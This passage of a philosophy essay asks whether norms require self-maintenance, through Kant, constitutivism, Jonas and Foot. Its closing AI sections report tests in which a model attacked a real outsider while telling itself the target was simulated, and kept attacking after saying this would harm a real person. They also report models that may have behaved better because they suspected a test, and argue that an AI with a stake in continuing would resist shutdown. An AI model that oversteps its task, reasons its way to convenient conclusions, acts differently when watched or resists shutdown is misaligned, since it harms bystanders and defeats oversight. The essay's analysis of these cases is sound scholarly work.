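4. Her more abstract thoughts about how to act are connected to action only through moral inquiry. So if moral inquiry didn't move her, those thoughts would not be about anything either.
5. "Why should I act on my moral judgements?" is one of those abstract thoughts.
6. So if she takes herself to be asking a real question, she is already committed to being moved by her moral judgements.

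Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin reject the argument's starting point, arguing that only language and social practices can give a state content, so nothing inside a bacterium can be true or false. Ney replies with an idea from Ruth Millikan. One part of the bacterium has the function of producing states that correspond to the sugar gradient, and another part, whose function is to steer, can normally do so only if those states correspond to the gradient. That seems enough for a simple kind of truth. But Millikan explains such functions by natural selection. If she is right about functions, content doesn't depend on present self-maintenance, and the argument's first step fails.

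Step 4 is the hardest to accept. Someone can wonder whether a very large number is prime, and her thought is about the number even if it doesn't move her to do anything. Whatever explains how she can think about the number might also explain how she can think about morality without being moved by it.

Even if every earlier step holds, the conclusion does not fully answer the doubter. It requires only that her moral judgements *normally* move her to act. She can meet this requirement for years by keeping promises and returning lost wallets, and then ask why she should act on the one judgement that will lead to her death.

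Ney's argument is a form of constitutivism, which tries to derive oughts from what agency or thought requires. In Korsgaard's best-known version, to act is to make oneself into a unified agent, so anyone who acts is subject to the standards this involves. She thinks these include moral standards but not the virtues as Foot conceived of them, because a person could lack those virtues and still be fully an agent.

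Enoch objects that all such arguments make agency look like a game. The rules of chess apply only to someone who has a reason to play chess. In *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, Ferrero (2009) quotes Enoch's imagined sceptic, who would rather not play: "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent". A shmagent is very like an agent, but lacks whatever aim is supposed to be essential to agency. If Korsgaard says that nobody can act without trying to unify themselves, the sceptic replies that he will "shmact" instead. It seems that we could answer him only by showing that he has a reason to be an agent, and that this reason could not come from the requirements of agency.

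Ferrero thinks the comparison between agency and chess fails. A chess player can stop playing while she considers whether to go on, but nobody can suspend their agency while considering whether to be an agent, because weighing reasons is something that agents do. Agency also covers every other activity, including deciding to take up chess or give it up. So a shmagent who argues his case is already exercising agency. Ferrero doesn't try to show that any particular moral rule follows from agency, and he notes that agency might turn out not to be self-justifying.

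Enoch has replied that the fact that people can't help doing something doesn't show that they should do it. People can't help taking up space, but it would be odd to say that they ought to. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues instead that agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. This seems right as a general point, since a father owes his child care whether or not he had any reason to become a father. But the argument shows only that agency could be a source of reasons, not which reasons, if any, come from it.

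Ney answers that his argument ties morality to something more basic than agency. If moral motivation is necessary for a person's practical thoughts to be about anything, it is also necessary for them to be true or false. A would-be shmagent would need "shmintentionality" in place of thoughts about things, and thoughts that were "shmue" instead of true. Ney doubts that any such alternatives are coherent.

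Ney is probably right that nobody can argue without caring somewhat about truth. But an amoralist, someone who knows what morality requires and is unmoved by it, can care about truth as much as anyone. She can want to know exactly how much harm her lie will do, find out, and tell it anyway. Ney admits that his reply would not convince a determined amoralist. It would not even show that she was irrational, because it rests on a disputed and partly empirical theory of thought that she could reject without making a mistake in reasoning. He offers it as reassurance for people who accept the theory and sometimes doubt whether to act on their moral judgements, so it still gives the wolf, which has not accepted the theory, no reason to hunt.

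### Choosing to risk or end one's life

Even if agency is inescapable, a person can choose to risk or end their own life. For example, a man may volunteer for a lifeboat crew, knowing that storms sometimes kill the crew. A woman with an incurable illness may think for months about how she wants to spend her remaining time, talk to her family and doctors, and then decide to ask for help to die, where the law allows it.

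On Ho's view, both have misunderstood what is good for them, unless joining the crew somehow helps the man survive. Ney can better explain the volunteer's choice, because his theory allows sacrifices that bring others a very large benefit.

The woman is a harder case for Ney. Her death will end both her body and her mind, and it may do little for anyone else. He assesses traits rather than single acts, so he could say that her decision expresses independence of mind, which usually helps people survive. But even if it does, and her decision is right, it is hard to believe that it is right because the same trait helps other people survive.

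A defender of self-maintenance may say that she is malfunctioning. Many people who want to die are in a crisis that passes, often with treatment, and it is reasonable to think that their ability to regulate their thoughts and feelings has temporarily failed. Her months of reflection are some evidence that she isn't in such a crisis. If the defender replies that the decision itself proves a malfunction, then no one could reject survival on reflection, but only because the defender doesn't count any thinking that ends in rejecting survival as reflection.

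Ferrero discusses deliberate suicide because it looks like a way out of agency. He argues that a person who considers it is still an agent, not a shmagent, because she is trying to work out whether she has a good enough reason to go on. If she decides she hasn't, she must remain an agent long enough to carry out her decision. The standards of agency apply to her throughout, and none of them simply requires her to stay alive. So constitutivists can treat her decision as a use of reason, even if they think it mistaken. It is much less clear how a theorist who derives every norm from the agent's survival could do so.

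On Enoch's view, she is trying to discover what she ought to do, and facts about her metabolism can bear on that question but can't settle it by themselves. If a new drug could give her five good years, she might change her mind, and her reason would include both the fact that it would keep her alive and what she hoped to do with the time.

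## Kant's objection that survival cannot bind unconditionally

Kant would have told the incurably ill woman to stay alive, because he thought people have a duty to preserve their lives even in misery. But he denied that this duty, or any other, comes from a natural drive to survive. If he was right, no discovery about how organisms maintain themselves could ground a moral obligation.

### What reason is for

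Near the beginning of the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant considers why people can reason at all. He assumes that each organ of a living thing is the one best suited to its purpose. If nature's purpose for people were their preservation and happiness, he argues, reason would be a poor instrument, because instinct would guide them more safely. Instinct leads a squirrel to bury nuts for winter, for example, without any reasoning. Kant adds that people who put the most thought into enjoying life are often the least content, and that some of them come to hate reason. He concludes that reason's purpose must instead be to produce a good will.

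This argument is weak. Natural selection preserves organs that work well enough, even if they aren't the best possible. Reason also helps people survive where instinct wouldn't, as when people in the Arctic sew furs and store food.

Kant makes the point more carefully in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, where he grants that people need reason to look after their own welfare. But he argues that if they used it for nothing else, reason would only be another way of reaching the ends that other animals reach by instinct, and would not raise people's worth above that of other animals. Someone who thinks that reason is just another way of reaching those ends can accept this claim.

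### Wanting to live

Kant says that the good care most people take of their lives usually has no moral worth, because they do what duty requires for other reasons. He compares them to a shopkeeper who charges a child the same as everyone else because fair prices are good for business. He thinks staying alive has moral worth when someone in hopeless grief wishes for death but stays alive out of duty.

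This sounds harsh, but Kant needs only the modest point that the wish to live can't be what makes staying alive a duty, since someone who has lost the wish still has the duty. Christensen, who treats desires as stand-ins for what is good for a person, could agree, since a grieving man needs food whether or not he wants to live. So Kant also has to show that such needs can't be what makes staying alive a duty.

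A need is always a need *for* something. Kant says that a doctor's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing him are equally good as instructions, since each achieves its aim. "You need food to stay alive" is like the doctor's instructions. A grieving man can learn from it what staying alive requires, but not whether to stay alive. Kant calls this kind of instruction a hypothetical imperative, and he says that we can always "be rid of the precept if we give up the aim".

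Kant classed advice about happiness as hypothetical, even though he thought nobody can give up the aim of happiness. By the same reasoning, advice about survival would be hypothetical even if nobody can give up the aim of survival. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant says that even if everyone wanted the same things and agreed on how to get them, the agreement would be an accident and so couldn't create a law. If people couldn't help wanting those things, they would have no more duty to pursue them than someone has to yawn on seeing others yawn.

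Kant adds that a shared desire can set people against each other. Francis I of France supposedly said that he wanted whatever Charles V wanted, meaning Milan. Two shipwrecked sailors are in the same position if they both want a plank that will hold only one of them. By the rule "Do what keeps you alive", each should take it. The rule therefore can't help settle who gets the plank, as a moral rule should, although it is still coherent, since two chess players can both have reason to try to win.

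### The false witness and Anne Boleyn

Kant's false witness is the second of two cases. In the first, a man says that he can't resist his lust when he has the chance to satisfy it. Kant asks what he would do if he were to be hanged immediately afterwards on a gallows outside the house. He would surely control himself, so love of life can outweigh even a desire that feels irresistible.

The witness faces the same death if he refuses to lie, so his love of life now inclines him to lie. Yet he judges that he can refuse "because he is conscious that he ought".

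Kant uses these cases to explain how people know that they are free, so he takes it for granted that the witness ought to refuse. He calls our awareness of the moral law a "fact of reason", meaning that we can't derive it from anything we knew before. That leaves him little to say to an egoist like Ho, who could tell the witness that his sense of duty is a mistake. Kant also admits in the *Groundwork* that no example can prove that someone acted from duty alone, because a secret fear of disgrace might have moved them. But whatever the witness's motives, Kant's argument depends on the witness being right that he ought to refuse, and most people who imagine themselves in his place would probably agree with him.

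Kant tells a longer version of the story near the end of the *Critique of Practical Reason*, as a teacher might tell it to a ten-year-old boy. Powerful men want an honest man to join in slandering Anne Boleyn, whom Henry VIII has accused. They offer him gifts and high rank, and he refuses. Then his friends desert him, his relatives threaten to disinherit him, and a prince threatens his freedom and his life. Finally his family, facing poverty, begs him to give in.

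In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant imagines telling a ten-year-old boy about an honest man who is pressed to join in slandering an innocent, powerless person. The lie would benefit nearly every self-maintaining system the man belongs to, including his body, his family and perhaps his king's government. He still refuses, and Kant expects the boy's approval to grow into veneration. A biologist could explain the boy's reaction, since people are safer among honest witnesses. But this explains only why other people admire the man, not why he should ruin himself for someone who can do nothing for him.

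Kant is less certain about other sacrifices. He discusses a man who dies trying to save people from a shipwreck, much like the lifeboat volunteer. He thinks we admire this less than we otherwise would because the rescuer seems to have neglected a duty to himself. So Kant lets staying alive count against helping others, but only as one duty against another. He doesn't let it count against what he calls an indispensable duty, such as that of Juvenal's witness, who must not lie even when a tyrant threatens to roast him in a bronze bull.

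### The argument in steps

Kant never sets out the whole argument in one place, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Reason has some purpose other than keeping people alive, because instinct would do that better.
2. People who stay alive only because they want to do nothing of moral worth.
3. An ought that rests on an end binds only those who have that end, even if everyone has it by nature.
4. A moral ought binds people whatever their ends are, as the witness recognizes.
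5. So no moral ought rests on the end of survival.
6. So if there are moral oughts, they come from a law that reason gives itself.

Line 5 follows from lines 3 and 4 alone, so it doesn't matter much that Kant was probably wrong about instinct. To get from line 5 to line 6, he has to rule out every other source of moral oughts. Kant argues that if a law came from anywhere other than a person's own will, the person would need some further interest in obeying it, such as wanting a reward or fearing a threat. The law would then bind only people with that interest.

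The argument counts against both deriving moral oughts from self-maintenance and identifying the two. Its implications for the claim that only living things can be subject to oughts are less obvious. Kant thought that the moral law holds for every rational being, including God, but that the word "ought" doesn't apply to God, who always wills what is right anyway. The law takes the form of an ought only for beings whose wants can conflict with it. So Kant agrees that only beings with needs face oughts, but he thinks this is because their needs can lead them to act against the law.

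### Two meanings of "law"

Biologists who call a cell autonomous may seem to have found what line 6 requires. They would argue that a being is bound by the laws it gives itself, and that a cell gives itself the laws of its own organization and is therefore bound by them.

A Kantian will reply that "law" has changed its meaning. Barandiaran and Egbert's simulated cell needs a food concentration of at least about 1.09 to exist, whether or not anything represents that requirement. Kant says that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act "in accordance with the representation of laws". A woman who returns a book because she thinks borrowers should return things acts on a law in this second sense.

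She could also break that law by keeping the book. She would be no closer to death, and she would still owe the book to its owner. The cell, however, dies if its food stays below 1.09, and then there is no cell left for the norm to apply to.

Barandiaran and Egbert could object that their cell can also break its norm and survive, by swimming the wrong way and then turning back. That's true, so the Kantian needs to state the difference more carefully. The cell's detour is a mistake only because it brings the cell closer to death, but the woman would do wrong by keeping the book even if she prospered and lived to ninety.

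Kant's self-given law also differs in scope. The figure of 1.09 doesn't apply to a cell with different chemistry, but Kant describes a person as subject only to laws that are both of his own making and universal. The woman therefore can't think that borrowers should return books and make an exception for herself.

Defenders of self-maintenance can still say that a cell has norms of its own without saying that it legislates for itself in Kant's sense. But then they can't use Kant's explanation of why a self-given law has authority, so they need another.

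### Purposes in nature

Kant called organisms "natural purposes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* explains the term with his example of a tree, which is both cause and effect of itself in three ways. It produces other trees, it grows by converting what it absorbs into its own material, and its parts, such as the leaves, trunk and roots, keep each other alive.

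Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) contrasts a watch with an organism, whose parts produce one another. One wheel in a watch moves another but doesn't make it, and a watch can't replace a missing part or repair itself. Kant's idea of an organism is close to what the organizational account means by closure, but he denied that we can know that organisms really have purposes.

Kant tied purposes to intentions. Gambarotto and Nahas (2022), in *Teleology and the Organism*, describe his example of someone who finds a regular hexagon in the sand of a deserted island and concludes that somebody must have drawn it. Kant thought organisms affect us similarly. We can't think of them as organized at all, he wrote, "without also thinking that they were produced intentionally". But natural science can't appeal to a divine designer, because nobody could ever experience one. So he treated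 purpose as a guide for research. An anatomist who finds an unfamiliar gland should ask what it is for, without claiming to know that anyone or anything intended it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hannah Ginsborg reads Kant as saying that we can regard organisms as subject to standards without supposing that anyone designed them. Defenders of the organizational account go further and treat purposes as real. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* argues that they can do this because they don't require a plan of the whole to come before the parts, only that the parts produce and maintain each other.

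Even if the organizational account is right that a blade of grass really has purposes, the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* raises a further difficulty. Kant says that judging a thing purposive because of its internal form is quite different from judging that its existence is an end of nature. The roots may be there for the sake of the grass, but that doesn't show that there ought to be any grass. Cattle need grass and people need cattle, but we still can't see why people have to exist. However far we follow such needs, Kant says, we never reach a "categorical end". This seems right, so the organizational account could fully explain what the parts of an organism are for and still leave open whether anyone ought to keep the organism alive.

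### Kant's own appeal to nature

A defender of self-maintenance can point out that Kant seems to break his own rule by appealing to a natural function in his argument against suicide. In the *Groundwork*, he considers a man who is weary of life and adopts, out of self-love, the principle of ending it when more life promises more suffering than pleasure. Kant asks whether this principle could be a universal law of nature. He says it couldn't, because the function of self-love is to promote life, and a nature that used the same feeling to destroy life would contradict itself.

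This looks like an argument from biological function to moral duty, and it is a bad one, because a feeling can promote life in most circumstances and end it in a few without contradiction, just as the honeybee's readiness to sting protects the hive and kills the bee.

A Kantian might answer that Kant is only testing whether the man's principle could be a law, not deriving the duty from the function of self-love. But the principle fails the test only if self-love has that function, so the argument still seems to need a fact about nature's purposes.

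Kant's second argument doesn't need one. He says that a man who kills himself to escape his troubles treats himself merely as a means to a bearable life. That claim is debatable, since the man may think he is respecting himself. However, according to an editorial note to the *Groundwork*, Kant relied on the idea of humanity as an end when he returned to suicide in his later *Metaphysics of Morals*. So the objection damages one of his examples but does not affect lines 3 to 6.

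The argument from self-love wouldn't help the witness's ruler in any case, because it forbids people to end their lives to avoid suffering, and the witness isn't doing that.

### Reason as transformed nature

Someone can accept that no moral ought rests on the goal of survival and still reject line 6, the claim that moral oughts must then come from reason alone. Fisher (2016), in *Natural and Ethical Normativity*, argues that ethical norms are grounded in the natural norms of organisms but not reducible to them. On her view, human beings shape themselves, and in doing so they add to natural norms and transform them into ethical ones.

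For example, people need food like other animals, but they also turn eating into meals, which have standards such as feeding a guest before oneself. A host who takes the last of the bread meets a natural need but fails as a host. We couldn't deduce this standard from facts about digestion, but it would make no sense for creatures that never got hungry.

Fisher's account has a clear advantage over Kant's on the moral status of human beings who can't reason. Kant calls beings with reason "persons" and beings without it "things", which makes it hard for him to explain what we owe to a newborn baby. Fisher bases what is distinctive about human ethics on rationality, but her ethical community includes human beings who lack it.

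It's less clear that Fisher has refuted line 6. Kant accepts that every act of willing has some content, which often comes from people's needs. For example, he says that helping others to be happy can be a duty because I can't make my own happiness a rule for everyone without including theirs, not because everyone happens to want other people to be happy. He could likewise say that hunger explains what hospitality consists in, while reason explains why the host has to provide it. To answer him, Fisher would have to show that the natural norm supplies some of the duty's authority as well as its content. The idea that self-shaping transforms natural norms doesn't show this by itself.

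Soon after Kant, Schelling and Hegel rejected his sharp division between nature and freedom. Gambarotto and Nahas report that both praised his idea of purposes internal to organisms but thought he had failed to develop it, because he recognized only mechanical causes as real powers in nature. Schelling held that organisms look purposive because they are purposive. Philosophers who hold this view today argue that autonomy comes in degrees, from a cell that maintains itself to a person who acts on principles. They think that thinking grows out of life but is a distinct form of autonomy.

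This answers the charge about "law" to some extent, since the two meanings could mark an early and a late stage of one development. It also helps explain how animals came to reason. But continuity between the stages doesn't show that both have authority. A baby gradually becomes an adult who can sign a contract, and it doesn't follow that a baby's scribble binds anyone. If rational autonomy has features of its own, the power to bind could be one of them. Gambarotto and Nahas say that the path to a scientifically acceptable theory of internal purposes is still open, so the account of the first stage needs work too.

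### Life's claim on others

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas rejected line 3, which says that an ought resting on an end binds only those who have the end. His *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) argues that some ends make a claim on people who don't share them. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A living thing exists only by constantly acting to stay in existence, so it affirms its own life and resists death.
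2. A world that contains purposes is better than one that contains none.
3. So the existence of beings with purposes is good in itself, whatever anyone wants.
4. What is good in itself makes a claim on anyone who has the power to protect or destroy it.
5. So people ought to protect such beings, and above all the future of humanity.

Jonas's main example is a newborn baby, who needs care. He thought that anyone who looks at the baby can see that they ought to provide some. This obligation doesn't seem to depend on whether the onlooker likes babies.

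This is the boldest reply to Kant, and its example is powerful, but the argument depends mostly on its second line. Jonas treated that line as self-evident, so he added a value to the biology instead of finding one there. Kant had said that the purposes inside a blade of grass don't show that grass ought to exist. Jonas disagreed, but gave no further argument that would persuade someone who doesn't already find purposes valuable. A tapeworm also affirms its own life, yet the doctor seems to have no duty to keep it alive.

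Even if Jonas was right, he didn't show that people are bound to preserve *themselves*. He thought it an open question whether an individual may commit suicide, and denied only that humanity may. His view does give the witness one reason to refuse, because the honourable man affirms his life too and the witness has the power to help destroy it. But the same reasoning applies to the witness's own life. If both lives are at stake, they weigh equally, and Jonas's principle doesn't explain why the witness should tell the truth.

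### Morality without unconditional oughts

Philippa Foot rejected line 4. In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), written long before she developed her theory of natural goodness, she denied that moral oughts give everyone, whatever their ends, a reason to act.

Philippa Foot compared morality with etiquette, which had a rule that people should reply in the third person to an invitation written in the third person. The rule still applies to a guest who thinks it silly, so its "should" doesn't depend on what he wants. But few philosophers would call him irrational for ignoring it. So an ought can be unconditional in form without giving everyone a reason to comply, and Kant needs to show that moral oughts do give everyone a reason. Foot thought that nobody had shown this, and that a man who doesn't care about morality may be a villain without making any mistake in his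 reasoning.

Kant is more vulnerable to this challenge than he may seem. He says in the *Groundwork* that every imperative that looks categorical might actually be hypothetical, and that he hasn't yet proved that any are categorical. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* he falls back on the "fact of reason". Foot could accept that people feel unconditionally bound and attribute the feeling to how their parents and teachers talked to them.

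On Foot's view, a witness who cares only about his own safety would still act wrongly if he lied, but he might have no reason not to. Many people find this hard to believe, and Foot later changed her mind. But in 1972 she didn't think accepting this would weaken morality. She suggested that moral people could see themselves as volunteers fighting for liberty and justice, not as conscripts. She noted that during the siege of Leningrad, people weren't troubled by the thought that only their fellow citizens' devotion to the city stood between them and the Germans.

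If Foot was right in 1972, defenders of self-maintenance don't have to find an ought that binds everyone unconditionally, which Kant said they could never find. But they still have to explain why survival should be the end that counts. Foot's volunteers act for the sake of liberty and justice, ends for which people have often died.

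## AI systems that follow norms without maintaining themselves

Current language models can state rules, but unlike bacteria they don't keep themselves going. Developers train these programs on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A model will answer 408 if asked to multiply 17 by 24, and if it is shown the bookkeeper's working, it will find the one she forgot to carry. With access to other software, it can also work as an "agent", spending hours on a task that somebody has set it. People pay for the electricity, replace broken chips and store the weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds. Getting a sum wrong doesn't affect whether the model keeps running.

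These systems matter most to the precondition claim, that only living things can be subject to oughts. If a model that writes 308 has broken a norm that applies to the model itself, the claim is false, at least for norms of reasoning. A defender of the claim will answer that the norm is ours and that we apply it to the model's output as we would to a calculator's.

### Nothing to lose

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) defend this answer in detail in *Transforming Agency*. They ask whether ChatGPT and similar systems meet the three conditions for agency that Barandiaran helped set out in 2009.

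They argue that a language model fails the individuality condition because it does nothing to produce or sustain itself. It isn't even clear what the individual would be. It might be the weights, which transform any incoming text, the text being processed, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes.

An AI system of this kind fails the normativity condition because acting badly does not put it in danger of falling apart. During training it has something like a goal, but that goal comes from a loss function, a formula that engineers choose for scoring its output.

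Barandiaran and Almendros reach a mixed verdict on asymmetry. A bare model only responds to the text it receives and keeps no trace of it afterwards. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. But a model also reads its own output as it writes, and engineers can give it stored notes, plans and tools, so it can partly steer itself. They conclude that it is an automaton people can converse with, a "library-that-talks".

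Barandiaran and Almendros's observation that a model never realizes it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it to look is out of date. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated tests in which a model called Opus 5 stopped mid-task, writing "Hmm, wait. Let me reconsider", because it might be about to harm real people. It then persuaded itself that they weren't real. Barandiaran and Almendros could give up the observation and keep their main argument, since a model that catches its own errors may still have nothing to lose by making them.

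An AI model helps to produce the conditions for its own running, because good answers attract customers whose money pays for its electricity, and a company will sooner or later retire a model that answers badly. But a café's coffee machine also helps to keep itself running in this way. Lewis-Martin's view is that companies maintain themselves. If so, a model might have a function in a company much as a kidney has one in a body, since the company makes the model and keeps it running, and the model helps to keep the company in business. The model's errors would then be malfunctions by the company's standard, but a false answer that kept customers paying would meet that standard. On the organizational account, the norms still belong to the people and organizations that build and use the model.

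### Machines with living parts

The 2009 definition of agency by Barandiaran and colleagues doesn't require an agent to be alive. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) argues that some systems already meet it without being alive as wholes.

Her first example is a person working with a phone or a computer program, where each continually affects what the other does next. She counts the pair as a single agent that marks itself off from its surroundings and acts on them for the sake of something it values. But she accepts that the pair meets these conditions only because the person does. The example therefore shows nothing about whether the phone or program is an agent, just as we learn nothing about a calculator when someone who is already an agent uses it for bookkeeping.

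The systems theorist John Mingers argues that a group doesn't produce its members as a cell produces its enzymes. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had proposed that a group's components are communications, each of which produces more communications. Mingers replies that people produce communications, and that Luhmann doesn't explain how. For this reason, Tomczyk doubts that a group could be autonomous without living members, though she still thinks groups can be agents.

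If Luhmann were right, a set of AI agents that kept sending one another messages might seem to qualify as self-maintaining. Needing electricity from outside would not rule them out, since a cell needs food from outside too. But they would have no tendency to keep the exchange going when it faltered, unless somebody had built one in.

Tomczyk also lets observers draw a system's boundaries in different ways. Fred Cummins points out that if we treat the mother cat and the kitten she warms as one system, the family is warming itself. This raises the same difficulty as the bee and her colony, since a person, a model and the pair together could each have different norms. Tomczyk sets wholly artificial systems aside, but she doesn't rule out that someone will build an autonomous one. She expects it would work like an organism without being biologically alive.

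### A rule stated and broken

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to models on general release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it tried to attack a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

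While it was attacking this person, the model described them as a simulated character in the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues at the institute wanted to know whether better information would have stopped it. They recreated the situation in a simulation without internet access. On a long task, a model periodically has to work from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the target was a real person unrelated to the test. Then they either let the model continue its task or asked it direct questions.

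After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but it kept attacking just as often. With all 16 clarifications, it continued in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

A system can state a rule, and apply it correctly when asked, without the rule governing what it does. A model's good answers about ethics therefore don't prove that it follows the norms it describes.

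It is harder to show that Mythos 5 did what it judged to be wrong. In the main comparison, the answers and the attacks came from separate continuations of the same summary, so the run that answered was not the run that attacked. The model may not have considered whether the attack was wrong while it was working, just as a person absorbed in a job can do something she would condemn if asked about it. Explicit reasoning about harm to real people appeared in 11 to 57 per cent of attacking runs, depending on the model.

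The wording of the question also mattered. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause real harm. When the researchers asked instead whether the target was real, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

Barandiaran and Almendros might take the case as confirmation that a system with nothing at stake can say the right thing and still act wrongly. But other models with no more at stake than Mythos 5 behaved very differently. The researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios in which an attack on an outsider would break the rules of the exercise. Mythos 5 attempted such an attack in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Opus 5 in 1 per cent and the later Opus 5.5 in none. Self-maintenance can't explain these differences, because none of the models maintains itself.

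The low figures may make the newer Anthropic models look better than they are, however. These models were much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their conduct, and the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement is due to that suspicion. The improvement may partly resemble the restraint of Kant's lustful man, who controls himself because there is a gallows outside the house.

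### What training favoured

On the selected-effects account, a part gets its function from what selection favoured, so a system might have functions without maintaining itself. Training is at least similar to selection, since it changes the weights gradually in whatever direction improves the score. The standard account is about parts that organisms inherit, whereas a model in training is a single network that engineers keep adjusting. But Vicente suggests that an inner state acquires a function when it comes to guide behaviour because doing so helps, and this seems to fit training quite well. A model could then malfunction by a standard that doesn't depend on what its present users want.

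It might be the wrong standard, though. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the target was real, they collected 15 kinds of bad argument from the answers. One was that the target was simulated because it used AI tools for programming, which many real programmers also do. Every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have let the task continue. They suspect that training may have favoured reasoning that reaches convenient conclusions, whatever the evidence. They had no access to details of the training, so their evidence for this is indirect.

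If they are right, the bad reasoning was not a malfunction on the selected-effects account, because it did what training had favoured. Haugeland's bird was also working properly when it avoided a harmless yellow butterfly. Anthropic presumably wanted sound reasoning, but a designer's wishes don't determine what a selection process rewards.

A selectionist could answer that most of the rewards in training went to sound reasoning, so sound reasoning is the real function and convenient reasoning is a side effect. That may be true, but checking it would require knowing which tasks the model trained on and how it succeeded at them.

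### Correction by other people

Heras-Escribano and colleagues argue from Wittgenstein that rules exist only in shared practices. On that view, whether a system can follow norms should depend on whether it takes part in correcting and being corrected, not on whether it maintains itself. Language models learned from human writing, including arguments about who had made a mistake. They revise their answers when users point out errors, and they also correct users, for example when a bookkeeper asks a model to check her sums.

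A participant in a practice has to be able to recognize a mistake and act differently in new cases. A thermostat can't do this, even though a technician can correct it when it reads two degrees high. Language models often can within a conversation. But a correction doesn't change the model's weights, so the model may make the same mistake with the next user unless someone saves a note or retrains it. A two-year-old who learns that a word is rude may remember it the next day, though the model can explain far better than the child why the word is rude.

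Mythos 5 also resembles Wittgenstein's pupil, who is told to add 2, writes 1004 after 1000, and insists that this is right by the rule as he understood it. The exercise included attacks on simulated targets, and the model took this target to be simulated, so by its own interpretation it was also following the rule. With enough reinterpretation, any attack would fit the rule. The pupil is wrong because other people's practice settles what counts as adding 2, and the model was wrong for a similar reason.

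This gives us a standard that the model failed to meet. It is less clear whether the model failed as a participant. An instruction not to attack usually stopped it, but facts that should have made the instruction unnecessary had no effect. We would say that a trainee who behaved like this could follow orders but did not yet understand the rule.

### A law the system represents

Kant held that the moral law applies to every rational being, so he could not exclude a machine merely because it isn't alive. He would ask whether the machine acts on a law that it represents and gives to itself.

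Models represent rules, at least in the sense that they can state them, apply them to new cases and argue from them. In some of its answers, Mythos 5 used the rule against attacking outsiders as a premise. It argued that no proper exercise would require an attack on an uninvolved person, so this person must be part of the exercise. This is like a man concluding that the umbrella in his hand must be his own because he would never steal.

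This kind of reasoning would not have surprised Kant, who says in the *Groundwork* that people tend to quibble with the strict laws of duty and bend them to suit their wishes. He didn't conclude that the laws fail to bind people. So the model's behaviour doesn't rule out that a law can bind it, though it doesn't show that one can.

On Kant's view, a being faces an ought only if its wants can conflict with the law. The researchers think the bias in Mythos 5's reasoning probably came from a pull towards finishing its task. If that pull counts as a want, a system can meet Kant's condition without needing anything to stay alive.

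A Kantian would ask why a model complies when it does. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never attempted an attack on an outsider in the 100 scenarios, but in its written reasoning it mostly gave practical obstacles as its reasons. Opus 5 mostly gave the limits of the exercise or the harm to others. GPT-5.5 therefore resembles Kant's self-interested shopkeeper, and only Opus 5 appears to act on a law. This appearance may be misleading, because the researchers say they can't verify whether a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its behaviour. Kant likewise thought that people's true motives can't be verified.

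The hardest question is whether a model could give itself a law. A model gets its rules from training, but people also get theirs from outside, from parents and teachers, so the origin of a rule can't decide this. For Kant, a person makes a law their own by willing it as a law for everyone. A model can say that it endorses a rule, but training has shaped that statement too, and Mythos 5's answers poorly predicted what it would do. It seems reasonable for a Kantian to leave the question open. Barandiaran and Almendros can't, because they rule out any system with no norms of its own before the question of laws arises.

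### Accepting shutdown

Some developers now write down the norms their models should follow. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft that Microsoft released in September 2026 to guide the development of its models from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts, according to *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Reuters, 2026). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

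These rules fit awkwardly with the view that genuine norms require self-maintenance. On that view, a model that accepts shutdown because it has no stake in continuing follows only Microsoft's norms. To give it norms of its own, a developer would have to give it such a stake, and then its most basic norm would count against accepting shutdown.

The conflict is real, though a defender can soften it. Organisms sometimes do things that kill them, as a honeybee does when it stings, and Ney accepts that dying for others can be virtuous. And if habits can generate norms by sustaining themselves, perhaps a model could maintain a character made of habits, including a willingness to be switched off. But a character that resisted shutdown would maintain itself at least as well, so the developer would need some other reason to prefer the one that accepts it.

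Shutdown also may not end the system. The weights stay in storage, and someone can start the model again the next day, which nobody can do with a dead bacterium. Shutdown ends the current run, but the weights are lost only if every copy is deleted. As with the bee, we would need to know which system has to survive, the run or the weights, before we could say whether the model had failed.

An AI agent could do people's accounts for money, rent its own computers and replace them when they break. On the organizational account, it would have a better claim to norms of its own than an ordinary model that a company keeps running. Suppose that this agent and an ordinary model both multiply 17 by 24, write 308, then check their working and find the same mistake. A defender of the precondition claim has to say that only the agent ought to have got it right, and that the model merely produced a wrong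 answer, as a faulty calculator might. It seems odd for that difference to depend on which of them maintains itself.

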